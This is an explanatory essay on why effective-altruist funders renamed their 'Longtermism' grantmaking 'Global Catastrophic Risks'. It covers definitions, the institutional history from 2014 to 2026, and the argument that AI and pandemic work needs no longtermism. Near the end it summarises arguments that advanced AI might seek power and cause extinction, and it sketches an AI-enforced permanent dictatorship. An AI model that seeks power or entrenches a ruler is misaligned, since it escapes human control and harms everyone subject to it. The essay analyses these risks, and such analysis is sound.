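# From "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks": Why Funders Changed the Label and Whether Strategy Changed With It

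## What longtermism, existential risk and global catastrophic risk mean

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025, changed the name of its grantmaking on advanced AI and pandemics from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks". Two smaller organisations made similar changes, as Barnes (2023) noted in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a share of their income to charity, began to describe its work in this area as reducing global catastrophic risks. The Longtermism Fund, which it ran with the donor advisers at Longview Philanthropy, became the Emerging Challenges Fund. It is much less clear whether the grants, or the reasons for making them, changed along with the names.

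These organisations belong to or work closely with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research group with similar ties, describes it as a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others and put them into practice. The movement's members compare causes that most charities never consider together, such as malaria nets, factory farming and asteroid defence, and sort them into a few broad categories. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of terms* gives two reasons for renaming one category from "Longtermism" to "Global Catastrophic Risks". The risks in it could threaten many people in the near future as well as in the long term, and the new name pairs better with "Global Health and Wellbeing", the funder's other portfolio.

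### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that people today should treat improving the long-run future as one of their most important moral tasks. Open Philanthropy breaks it into three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better or worse. Only the first is a moral claim, and a critic can accept it and still doubt that anyone today can foresee, let alone influence, what happens centuries from now. None of the premises is about catastrophes, and none implies that people alive today matter less.

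Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a more demanding view, on which effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices. By "the far future" they mean everything after some distant point, say a hundred years from now. Their thesis concerns decisions such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career, and it has two parts:

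- Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

They judge options by their prospects at the time of the decision. A companion thesis applies the same idea to what people ought to do, rather than to which option has the most value.

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending to help people in the near future with spending to reduce the risk of extinction. Bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives, which they treat as roughly the most good that $100 can do in the near future. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, and their restricted estimate, which allows only for life on Earth, is 10¹⁴. Even on the restricted estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of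 a percentage point is worth a million lives (10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶).

The cost of such a reduction is harder to estimate. For asteroid detection, where the data are best, they find that $100 does far more good than it would if spent on bednets on the main estimate, but far less on the restricted one, at 0.00003 lives. For AI, they find that spending to improve the far future does more good on every estimate, but the inputs are their own judgements that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would avert 1% of that risk. Strong longtermism therefore depends on empirical claims as well as ethics. Someone who cares equally about all generations could reject it because they expect the future to be short, or because they think nobody knows how to improve it.

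### Existential risk

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential risk as the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that a catastrophe is not existential under this definition if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at about 1 in 1,000. On those figures, roughly forty-nine out of fifty such wars would not be existential catastrophes.

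In another respect the definition is broad, because it does not require anyone to die. The criterion is the loss of a good future for humanity, which a permanent tyranny could cause as well as mass death.

"Potential" is hard to measure. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, says that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to and surveys the possible meanings. One choice is whether to judge an event by how things turn out or by what one could expect when it happened. Suppose that a war leaves humanity a one-in-ten chance of recovery, and humanity recovers. The war was not an existential catastrophe if judged by the outcome, but it may well have been one if judged by humanity's prospects the day after.

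### Global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that does very great harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. There is no agreed threshold for how great the harm must be. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that did much to establish the field, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledge that the term "lacks a sharp definition" and use it loosely for risks that might seriously damage human well-being across the world. They include an event that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, and they deliberately leave the range between vague. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, reports the higher pair of figures as the cut-off, although the editors did not set one.

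By the 2008 standard, global catastrophes have happened repeatedly. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the Black Death, both world wars, the 1918 influenza and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Shulman and Thornley use "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, a threshold 500 times as high, and note that no such event has ever happened. The 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people, so it meets the 2008 definition but falls short of Shulman and Thornley's by a factor of at least 50.

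Other definitions have no numbers or use softer ones. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024, a reprint of a 2018 paper) describes scenarios that could, in severe cases, kill a significant portion of humanity. Open Philanthropy asks how much a grant reduces the chance of an event that "endangers billions of people", which is a much lower threshold than killing them.

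The term may not mean the same thing in a 2015 document as in one from 2026, even when both come from the same funder. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, then defined GCRs as risks bad enough to change humanity's very long-term trajectory for the worse. Either extinction or a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards could qualify. That definition includes a longtermist concern. The current one, in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, requires only severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale, and its example is a pandemic that collapses the world economy.

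### A moral view and a class of events

Longtermism is a claim about what matters, which people can accept or reject, while "global catastrophic risk" names a class of events. People can only argue about which events belong to that class, how likely they are and what would prevent them. A funder that switches from the first label to the second is now describing what it works on instead of why, so the switch alone doesn't show whether it has abandoned longtermism.

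A person can therefore be a longtermist without funding work on global catastrophic risks, and vice versa. A longtermist may decide it is best to invest money for later generations to spend, an option Greaves and MacAskill take seriously, and never fund pandemic work. Someone with no interest in the distant future may fund pandemic work because a pandemic could kill her children. Open Philanthropy's glossary defines the two terms separately, one as an approach to doing good and the other as a portfolio of work, as one would expect if the new name did not replace the old idea.

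Organisations also use "GCR" as the name of a budget, which can include work that falls outside the definition. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied to Barnes that his organisation treats "reducing global catastrophic risks" as "a kind of superset". Donors can support the area to safeguard future generations or to protect people alive now, and Giving What We Can is willing to include recommendations there that make sense only to a longtermist.

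When a funder renames its portfolio from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks", the new name also doesn't show how much weight the funder gives possible future people. Bostrom and Cirkovic say that controversial issues in value theory, above all how much weight those people deserve, determine how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser global one. The funder still needs a view on this, at least when it must choose between preventing a likelier disaster and preventing a worse one.

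### Five cases

The table applies the terms to five imagined outcomes. GCR has two columns because its definitions give different results. The last column shows whether a longtermist would give the outcome great weight because of its effects on the far future, since longtermism is not a category of event.

| Outcome | GCR, if serious harm to human well-being is enough | GCR, if 5 billion people must die | Existential catastrophe | Great weight for a longtermist |
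|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills half of humanity, which then recovers | Yes | No | No | Only if the recovery is incomplete |
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent worldwide dictatorship with few deaths | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A safe but mediocre future | No, on a plain reading | No | Only if permanent | Yes |
| Mass suffering of digital minds | Doubtful | No | Depends on one's values | Yes, if it lasts and such minds matter |

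The pandemic would kill about four billion people, which is more than any disaster on record but still below Shulman and Thornley's threshold. It is not existential either, though only because the example assumes a recovery, which nobody living through such a pandemic could count on. Beckstead sees little basis for confidence that civilisation would resume its course after a shock far larger than those it has recently survived. The scientific and social progress of the last few centuries has no precedent, historians disagree about what caused it, and no catastrophe since it took off has killed much more than 5% of the world's population.

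Beckstead guesses that recovery is much more likely than not. But he thinks catastrophes with hundreds of millions of deaths are far more probable than extinction, with AI as a possible exception. He concludes that the two threaten humanity's long-term potential about equally. The weakest part of his argument is the chance of a failed recovery, which he calls highly uncertain.

Every label covers extinction, though for different reasons. If only deaths count, extinction is about twice as bad as the pandemic, because it kills eight billion people instead of four billion. A longtermist who also counts the people who would otherwise have lived later will find it many orders of magnitude worse. Barnes makes the same point with a smaller difference in deaths, comparing a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. If humanity recovers from the first, the difference is still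 enormous for such a longtermist, and Barnes complains that looking at GCRs alone mostly misses it.

Some transitions to totalitarian rule could involve little bloodshed or economic damage, according to *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. Bostrom and Cirkovic nonetheless count worldwide tyrannies as possible global catastrophes, because their definition is based on well-being. Greaves and MacAskill sketch how such a regime might become permanent. A ruler with a lead in AI could put down every rebellion with automated police and soldiers, then hand control to an AI system that shares his goals and does not age.

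This case also complicates the claim, which Bostrom and Cirkovic share with Open Philanthropy, that existential risks are a subset of GCRs. The claim holds if harm to well-being is enough to make something a global catastrophe, but if only deaths count, a bloodless and permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe without being a global one, and the two categories only overlap.

A mediocre future also challenges the subset claim. In this scenario, humanity avoids every disaster and lives for a million years, but never rises above about today's standard. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another forum post, quotes a long passage in which Ord accepts that this could be an existential catastrophe. He reasons that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, anything that makes that state permanent destroys our potential. He compares this to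 parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no suffering at the time but harms the child for life.

Most people would hesitate to call a comfortable million years a global catastrophe. Barnes observes that humanity could succeed at preventing GCRs and still reach either 1% or 99% of its potential. A mediocre future counts as an existential catastrophe only if the mediocrity is permanent. If later generations could still improve matters, a longtermist would regret the delay but not call it existential.

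No one has shown that digital minds, meaning computer systems with conscious experiences, exist. If they came to exist in large numbers and suffered, the harm could be vast even while humans prospered. Greaves and MacAskill include such beings in their totals for the future, provided that their moral status is at least comparable to ours, so lasting suffering on this scale would weigh heavily in their view. Whether it would also be an existential catastrophe depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is, and whether a prosperous human civilisation that depends on suffering has fulfilled any of it.

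The GCR definitions mostly do not cover a catastrophe that harms only digital minds. Bostrom and Cirkovic's basic definition refers to human well-being, although they mention "other morally relevant beings" when they explain how to measure the scope of a risk. Coefficient Giving writes of harm "to humans on a global scale", which would exclude such a catastrophe.

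## How the label entered philanthropy, gave way to longtermism and returned

"Global catastrophic risk" is the older label. Bostrom and Cirkovic's book of that name came out nine years before anyone proposed the word "longtermism", and the people who built Open Philanthropy were already using the older label to group causes in 2014. They named a portfolio "Longtermism" in 2021 and dropped the name in 2023. That change was partly a return to the older label, although it now covered fewer risks.

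### Before longtermism had a name

Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He used cost-benefit analysis to ask what governments should do about asteroid strikes, bioterrorism, abrupt global warming and the remote possibility that a particle accelerator could destroy the Earth. In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic published a single volume covering asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

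Donors and researchers soon began building organisations around the same grouping. Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, started the Skoll Global Threats Fund in 2009, whose programme ranged from pandemics and nuclear weapons to water shortages and conflict in the Middle East. Seth Baum, who had reviewed the 2008 book, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, with Tony Barrett in 2011. In 2012 the investor László Szombatfalvy set up the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm.

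The bodies' names and lists of threats differed slightly. Skoll's list included regional conflicts, which most definitions of a global catastrophe would exclude. But a donor could support any of these bodies purely out of concern for people alive at the time, and nobody yet had a single word for the view that the very distant future should guide what we do now.

### GiveWell Labs chooses its causes

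Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, and the project was meant to look more widely (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). Its founders included Alexander Berger and Holden Karnofsky, and most of the money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The project became an independent organisation in 2017.

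In 2014 the staff set a "stretch goal" of making substantial commitments in two categories, global catastrophic risks and US policy. They chose these because they felt they knew how to investigate both kinds of cause, and they wanted to commit soon so that they could learn to hire specialists and find grants. A commitment meant roughly one employee spending much of their time on a cause for several years, with a budget of $5 million to $30 million a year. Early in 2015, Open Philanthropy reported that it had since decided to keep a longer list of priorities and to aim to be close to one "big bet" within six months. A big bet could be a grant of at least $5 million or a full-time hire.

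It ranked the risks by how much harm each could do (importance), whether useful work was possible (tractability) and how much other funders were already doing (crowdedness). It judged importance mainly by the chance of a "massive global disruption to civilization" within the next century.

Biosecurity came top. Open Philanthropy considered it the most threatening risk on the list, with the possible exception of AI. Governments spent a great deal on preparedness and philanthropists very little, so a private funder might improve how the public money was used. The field was also complicated enough to need a specialist. The next group of causes looked serious and fundable, but not yet suited to a full-time effort:

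- **Geoengineering**, or deliberate intervention in the climate. Few people worked on it, so a funder might have to persuade researchers to enter the field before it could support them.
- **Artificial intelligence.** Two people attended a conference for Open Philanthropy that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, had organised. An open letter after the conference convinced Open Philanthropy that many relevant experts took the risks seriously. Then Elon Musk committed $10 million to research, and Open Philanthropy was unsure what opportunities would be left.
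- **Geomagnetic storms**, which could damage electrical grids. The consultant David Roodman was still working through conflicting claims about how bad they could be.
- **Work that cuts across risks**, such as food security, forecasting and the governance of new technologies.

Open Philanthropy's staff had also looked into nuclear weapons and atomically precise manufacturing, the hypothetical construction of objects atom by atom. Open Philanthropy ranked causes lower if they seemed highly unlikely to cause a civilisation-wide disruption this century, or if it had found fewer useful ways to help that others were not already pursuing.

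The distant future was already part of the reasoning behind this list, although it looked like a list for anyone worried about the next hundred years. In Beckstead's account from the same year, a GCR had to be bad enough to alter humanity's very long-term trajectory. Open Philanthropy's writing on biosecurity shows the tension between near-term and long-term aims. Some projects would help against natural pandemics soon and against engineered ones later. They might be easier to sustain because people could verify their benefits in the short run, but they could also drift from "their long-run mission". Barnes had a similar worry about the label in 2023. In 2015, Open Philanthropy treated it as a problem for a programme officer to manage, and gave the difficulty of comparing projects with different time horizons as one reason for hiring one.

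### A word for the motive

People who cared most about the long-run future had mostly gone by descriptions such as "people interested in x-risk reduction", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. MacAskill (2019) argues in *Longtermism* that this phrase was jargon, that it was a double negative, less inspiring than a positive aim, and that many people took "existential risk" to mean only extinction. Finding a better term became more urgent because Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, and he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began leading discussions about alternatives. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017.

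MacAskill also pointed out that the term "existential risk" did not identify a motive. People could put existential risk first without caring much about the long term, and people who did care about the long term could work on other things, such as improving values or political institutions before some event makes the existing ones permanent, or speeding up economic growth, as the economist Tyler Cowen recommends. MacAskill wanted a word for their concern that did not commit them to any particular project. In 2023 funders chose a label that named the risks instead of the motive.

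His first definition of longtermism was what is now called strong longtermism. By July 2019 he wanted "longtermism" to mean a weaker claim. He expected many people to agree that the long-run future is one important priority, but many to object to calling it the most important one. He noted that environmentalists do not have to believe that protecting the environment always comes first.

But he would only weaken the definition so far. When commenters suggested that anyone who gives future people some weight might count as a longtermist, he replied that economists typically discount future wellbeing by something like 1.5% a year simply because it comes later. At that rate, a benefit 500 years from now counts for about 1/1,700 as much as the same benefit today. This still gives people in the distant future some weight, but in practice it makes any effect beyond a few centuries irrelevant, and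 he wanted the definition to exclude that view. In November 2021 he settled on the milder wording now in general use.

So MacAskill was already considering the word's public appeal when he decided what it should mean. Concerns about public relations, which people cite to explain the word's disappearance from funders' websites, predate 2023.

### Open Philanthropy divides itself in two

In June 2021 Berger became co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Karnofsky's announcement, *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*, formalised the existing split between the work each man led. Karnofsky kept "longtermism", which covered biosecurity, AI and the effort to recruit more people who wanted to safeguard the long-run future. Berger took "Global Health and Wellbeing", which covered global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. Each reported directly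 to the board.

Berger's half had until then been called "near-termist", and Karnofsky gave two reasons for dropping that term. "Global Health and Wellbeing" described the outcomes the work was meant to produce, and "near-termism" gave the "inaccurate impression" that the people doing the work did not value future generations.

Open Philanthropy kept the "longtermism" label in 2021, which left one half of the organisation named after results and the other after a philosophy. When it later explained that "Global Catastrophic Risks" made a better parallel to "Global Health and Wellbeing", it was correcting a mismatch it had created. Its other reason for the new name, that "longtermism" made AI and pandemics sound like distant problems, was nearly the reverse of Karnofsky's complaint about "near-termism". Both labels had led people to infer a view about time that the organisation did not hold.

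Karnofsky's summary of how the halves differed also had less to do with time than the labels implied. Besides the different questions they asked of a grant, he named two contrasts, both about evidence. Berger's side gave more weight to precedent and track record, which were often scarce in the areas where the longtermist side worked. Berger's side could also expect recognisable results within about ten years, while some of the premises behind the longtermist work might not become clear for decades. "Longtermism" was therefore also a name for giving on thin evidence. A donor who cared only about people alive now but was comfortable with long odds did not clearly fit either side. Berger's side did support some low-probability, high-upside work, but in policy and science rather than AI or pandemics.

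In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger called the two portfolios a "new way of describing our work". Open Philanthropy also divided its support for effective altruism this way. It planned a movement-building programme focused on global health and wellbeing, alongside its existing team for "Longtermist EA Movement-Building", whose work the grantmaker Claire Zabel had described that year. Open calls for funding used the same vocabulary, which brought it to people outside the philosophical debate over the definition of longtermism. Students and people early in their careers could apply if they were interested in "improving the long-term future", and academics could get money to develop courses on it.

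### The high point, and FTX

In August 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book about longtermism for general readers. Media coverage emphasized the distant future. WBUR, a Boston public radio station, titled its item *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now?* and introduced him as the philosopher who coined the term "longtermism". Barnes later remembered "much hype" around the launch and a community that had promoted the word rather aggressively.

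The Longtermism Fund opened in the same month. Giving What We Can proposed the fund, asked Longview to choose the grants, and wrote the public reports itself. The older Long-Term Future Fund already served donors who knew the field, and it often supported early-career researchers. According to *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, many donors, especially newcomers to the longtermist community, would prefer to give to larger organisations whose work took less background knowledge to understand. So in the summer of 2022, people designing a fund for donors with little background knowledge thought "Longtermism" was a good name for it.

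A much bigger funder, the FTX Future Fund, had entered the field earlier that year. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, created it to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and MacAskill was one of its advisers. Berger writes that Bankman-Fried quickly became a major funder in Open Philanthropy's areas and supported some of the same organisations. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its fraud came to light. MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund's team resigned, and grantees learned that they would never receive promised money or might have to return what they had. Berger stresses that Open Philanthropy never received donations from FTX, and that Karnofsky had warned shortly before the collapse against embracing the core ideas of effective altruism "without limits or reservations". The loss of such a large funder also influenced Open Philanthropy's budget plans.

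Berger wrote this in March 2024, after the vocabulary had changed, and he applied the new terms to earlier years. He used "global catastrophic risks" to describe both the work the Future Fund supported and the community that Open Philanthropy had been trying to help grow in 2022. In 2022, both would usually have been called "longtermist". Anyone who searches these documents for the older word will therefore underestimate how prominent it was.

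### The changes of 2023

Four names changed in 2023, and for most of them only a range of dates is known.

| Whose name | Old name | New name | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's portfolio | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | Between 10 May and the end of 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy's community-building team | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | By 27 November 2023 |
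| Giving What We Can's cause area | Safeguarding the long-term future | Reducing global catastrophic risks | By 28 November 2023 |
| The fund that Longview managed | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | November 2023 |

Open Philanthropy still referred to "our Longtermism portfolio" in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, published on 10 May 2023 (Berger, 2023). Berger's next annual review, published on 27 March 2024, uses "Global Catastrophic Risks" throughout. A footnote explains that Open Philanthropy changed the name "last year" because AI risk and biorisk "aren't only 'long-term' issues" and, in its view, both could threaten many people's lives in the near future. The footnote gives no other reason, but the glossary also cites a better parallel with "Global Health and Wellbeing".

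This is a sensible reason to prefer the new name, but it does not explain why the change came in 2023. Karnofsky had argued in 2021, in a series of essays that drew on Open Philanthropy's research, that this could be the most important century in history. An organisation that took that argument seriously already had reason to deny that AI was a problem for the distant future. That view was much easier to believe by 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a subject of mainstream politics. Berger says that continued rapid advances led him to expect more transformative outcomes, although some of his colleagues had expected such progress all along.

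Open Philanthropy's leadership had also changed. Karnofsky, who had run the longtermist half, decided to work full-time on AI risk, and Berger, who had run the other half, became sole chief executive in July 2023. This ended the arrangement that had produced the 2021 labels, in the same year that Open Philanthropy dropped one of them. Its footnote and glossary do not link the two events, which may have coincided by chance.

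The portfolio under the restored label differed from the 2015 programme. Open Philanthropy lists four cause areas in it: biosecurity, AI, forecasting, and building the community that works on these risks. The list omits geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, which had ranked just below biosecurity in 2015. But there was some continuity in staff. Howie Lempel, who had attended the AI conference on Open Philanthropy's behalf, returned after seven years away and by March 2024 was interim head of the whole GCR side.

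Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* gives the community-building team's former name but no reason for the change. The team says it wants more people to work on preventing catastrophes that could endanger billions. It says that "scope-sensitive" giving, which takes account of how many people a problem affects, often leads to this conclusion. It also hopes to protect "the future of human civilization", and all of this is consistent with longtermism.

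The old name contained both "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism", and the new one contains neither. The possibility that AI might kill people soon is a reason to drop "Longtermism", but it doesn't explain dropping "Effective Altruism".

Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* states that the category's new title better reflects "the causes and organisations we now recommend". In his reply to Barnes, Michael Townsend gave a different but compatible reason, that the category should suit donors with different motives. He added that his organisation had found some of the published arguments for separating catastrophic risk from longtermism compelling. He also remembered the old title as "creating a better future", a phrase that still appears in one of the page's headings.

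The text below the new title still relies heavily on the longtermist case. Giving What We Can writes that these risks are largest in scale when one considers future generations. Its list of reasons a donor might give elsewhere includes the beliefs that future people matter less than those alive today and that the future will not be especially big or good. These are reasons to doubt longtermism, but they count against preventing a pandemic in the 2030s only if most of the value of preventing it lies in later centuries, which the new title was supposed to leave open.

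The Longtermism Fund still had that name in its August 2023 grants report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023). That autumn, Giving What We Can began to assess the organisations whose advice it passes on to donors. Assessing the fund posed a conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can had started it and still wrote its reports. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, says that Giving What We Can stepped back partway through the assessment to reduce this conflict. Longview took over the fund completely, and past donors received notice of the handover and the new name on 28 November. Townsend assured readers that there was no "material change" to the grantmaking.

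All of this explains why the fund changed hands, but not why Longview left longtermism out of its new name. Longview didn't adopt the GCR label either, choosing "Emerging Challenges", which is vaguer than both. The fund kept its old purpose, however. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, a page written after the handover, describes it as supporting organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity".

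### The public-relations explanation

Barnes, an outside observer, listed most of these changes on 27 November 2023 and guessed that concerns about public relations were behind them "almost entirely". Within two days, two people with inside knowledge of some of the decisions disagreed.

Townsend, writing for Giving What We Can, said that the new name for its cause area "really was not based on PR", and that the organization had given up the fund's communications to be independent. Zabel, speaking only for herself, said that her reasons were not mostly about public relations. She had drafted and shared her case for recruiting people by talking about the risks themselves, instead of effective altruism or longtermism, in the summer of 2022.

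Zabel's date is earlier than FTX's failure that November, so the scandal cannot have been the origin of her argument. It could still have affected when she published it or how readily colleagues accepted it. Her comment is not an official account of why Open Philanthropy renamed the portfolio.

In another reply, a forum user called Arepo questioned whether there was much of a shift to explain. The Long-Term Future Fund was still operating, for example, and organisations close to the centre of the movement still seemed to favour longtermist projects. Giving What We Can's choices support Arepo's view to some extent. It had just created a Risks and Resilience Fund, whose name doesn't mention longtermism, and planned to split that fund's budget equally between the Long-Term Future Fund and the renamed Emerging Challenges Fund.

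However, the same review that contains Open Philanthropy's footnote also contains some evidence for Barnes's view. In it, Berger discusses a grant that helped buy Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford, as a conference venue. He regretted not objecting, because he had failed to see that people would mock it as an "effective altruist castle" and that the mockery would hurt organisations uninvolved in the purchase. He planned to hire a new head of communications and revise how Open Philanthropy presented itself to the public. He also wanted a little more independence from effective altruism, "a community and brand" that Open Philanthropy could not control.

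Berger does not connect any of this with the portfolio's name, but an organisation whose chief executive was thinking along these lines probably considered how its labels would sound. The suspicion is strongest for the community-building team, whose new name dropped the brand Berger wanted some distance from, and weakest for Giving What We Can, which denied it outright and had other reasons. For the portfolio as a whole, Barnes's "almost entirely" overstates the evidence.

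The two explanations are also harder to separate than the exchange on the forum suggests. When Open Philanthropy says that "longtermism" made urgent risks sound remote, it is describing how the word strikes outsiders, as Karnofsky was when he retired "near-termism". Barnes's real complaint is narrower, that an organisation picks a label because people will like it even though the label no longer describes why the organisation acts. Showing this would require evidence that longtermism was still the main motive for the grants, and the new names are not evidence either way.

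### Coefficient Giving, and the labels since

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to QOSHE's *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), a repost of a Vox article. It changed its name because it wanted to advise many more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and because people kept confusing it with other organisations. Some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI, and some applicants had thought it belonged to the Open Society Foundations. Neither reason concerned longtermism, and the organisation said that its mission and its relationship with effective altruism would stay the same.

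The new structure affected the GCR label. Coefficient Giving turned its focus areas into funds that outside donors can support individually. One is Navigating Transformative AI, the name Coefficient Giving had given its AI programme the month before. Another, the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, pays for work that cuts across several risks and for effective altruist groups focused on catastrophes. The capacity-building team now divides its grants between these two funds, but its members and the kinds of project it supports have not changed.

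"Global catastrophic risks" had been the name of half of the organisation. It is now also the name of a single fund, whose remit resembles the cross-cutting category at the end of the 2015 list. Coefficient Giving accepts that letting donors choose among funds may lead to a different balance of spending than it would recommend. These donors can fund AI safety without having an opinion on pandemics or considering what they owe to people in the distant future.

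Longview Philanthropy is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund. Its 2026 notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, explains that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention and that Longview is better suited to advising major donors. Donations already in progress could count towards the final grants if they arrived by 30 September 2026. In four years more than 2,000 people gave to the fund, which has granted over $3.5 million. Open Philanthropy's community-building team has given more than a hundred times as much, so whether renaming shifted large sums depends almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. The notice says Longview launched the fund in August 2022 to let any donor support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies", but doesn't mention that it was then called the Longtermism Fund.

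Giving What We Can has moved the other way. In 2026, its website lists "Existential Risk", with the tagline "Protect future generations", as one of three main cause areas, beside global health and animal welfare. "Global Catastrophic Risks" appears further down the same menu.

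## The argument that work on AI and biological risk does not need longtermism

Open Philanthropy dropped the "Longtermism" label mainly because AI and pandemics could threaten many people's lives soon. Others had already developed this idea into a full argument. The researcher Carl Shulman made the case in a 2021 podcast interview. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) says he appealed to what the US government is already willing to pay to save American lives. *Post 45* (Nanda, 2022), a blog entry subtitled "Simplify EA Pitches to 'Holy Shit, X-Risk'", urged effective altruists to stop opening with moral philosophy when talking to newcomers. About two months later, *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022) gave similar advice on the Effective Altruism Forum. A later forum post, *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, returned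 to the argument after a collection of academic essays on longtermism came out.

The versions differ in emphasis, but they share a structure:

1. There is a substantial chance of a catastrophe from AI or an engineered pathogen within the lifetimes of people now alive.
2. It would kill a large share of them.
3. Work that people can do now would lower that chance.
4. So the work is worth doing on a present-people view, which counts only benefits to people alive now.

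Future generations are not part of this argument. Alexander thinks this helps with audiences who are not philosophers, because they will argue about whether we are really likely to die soon instead of whether anyone can foresee the year 30,000. Nanda, who works on AI safety, says he gives people alive today much more weight than people in the distant future and does not really think of himself as a longtermist, but finds that this makes almost no difference to what he does.

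### How likely a catastrophe is

Nanda thinks AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and biological risk at least a 0.1% chance. He thinks these claims are enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommend, but admits that they are "really weird" and that newcomers should be sceptical.

Nanda's argument about AI starts from the human brain, which evolution produced with a crude method and under tight constraints, such as the brain's energy use and the width of the birth canal. Engineers might do better, and human ability is not an upper limit. It is also hard to specify exactly the right objective for an AI system. A system that could make plans, understood how power works and outperformed people at important tasks might have an incentive to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. Nanda put the chance that this ends in extinction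 at 10–20%, with high uncertainty.

On biological risk, Nanda asks readers to imagine COVID with the lethality of smallpox, which killed about 30% of those it infected. Laboratories have tried to breed bird flu that spreads between people, and some companies that make DNA to order would not stop a customer from requesting the smallpox virus. An engineered pathogen could be far worse than a natural one and might be released by accident or in an attack. Nanda says he has thought about biological risk much less than about AI.

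Alexander relied on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The forecast covers only when the technology will arrive, so the argument also needs an estimate of how likely its arrival is to end in disaster. Lifland took his figures from Ord, who put the risk this century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. All these numbers date from 2022 or earlier, before the release of ChatGPT, so they reflect what people believed when they made the argument. They differ by a factor of ten or more even among people who agree with its conclusion. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* gives no figure and claims only that the risk from AI need not be very high to be the most likely reason that you and your family die.

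A reader of Alexander's post, who also works on these risks, objected that the reasons for high estimates are brittle. In this reader's experience, people who disagree about the probability usually have different intuitions about esoteric questions, and it is easy to construct an equally plausible argument for a low number. The reader's own estimate came from years in the field, so other people would have to take it mostly on trust. Longtermists can accept this uncertainty because even if the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years were 1 in 1,000, the size of the future could still make it the most important problem. For someone who discounts the future heavily, that conclusion depends on the estimate being high.

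Nanda accepts that anyone who rejects his probabilities may find that the moral claims he wants to set aside matter much more. Leaving out the philosophy therefore makes the argument easier to follow but more dependent on forecasts.

### How many people it would kill

The second premise does not require extinction. If only living people count, a catastrophe that kills 99% of them is almost as bad as one that kills everybody, and it is much easier to imagine. Nanda points out that extinction would have to include Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. In the discussion that Barnes started in 2023, a forum user called titotal similarly argued that it is easy to imagine a virus that kills half the world's population, but hard to imagine one that reaches every bunker and remote village. This helps the present-people argument, which can count the benefit of preventing many disasters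 that humanity would survive.

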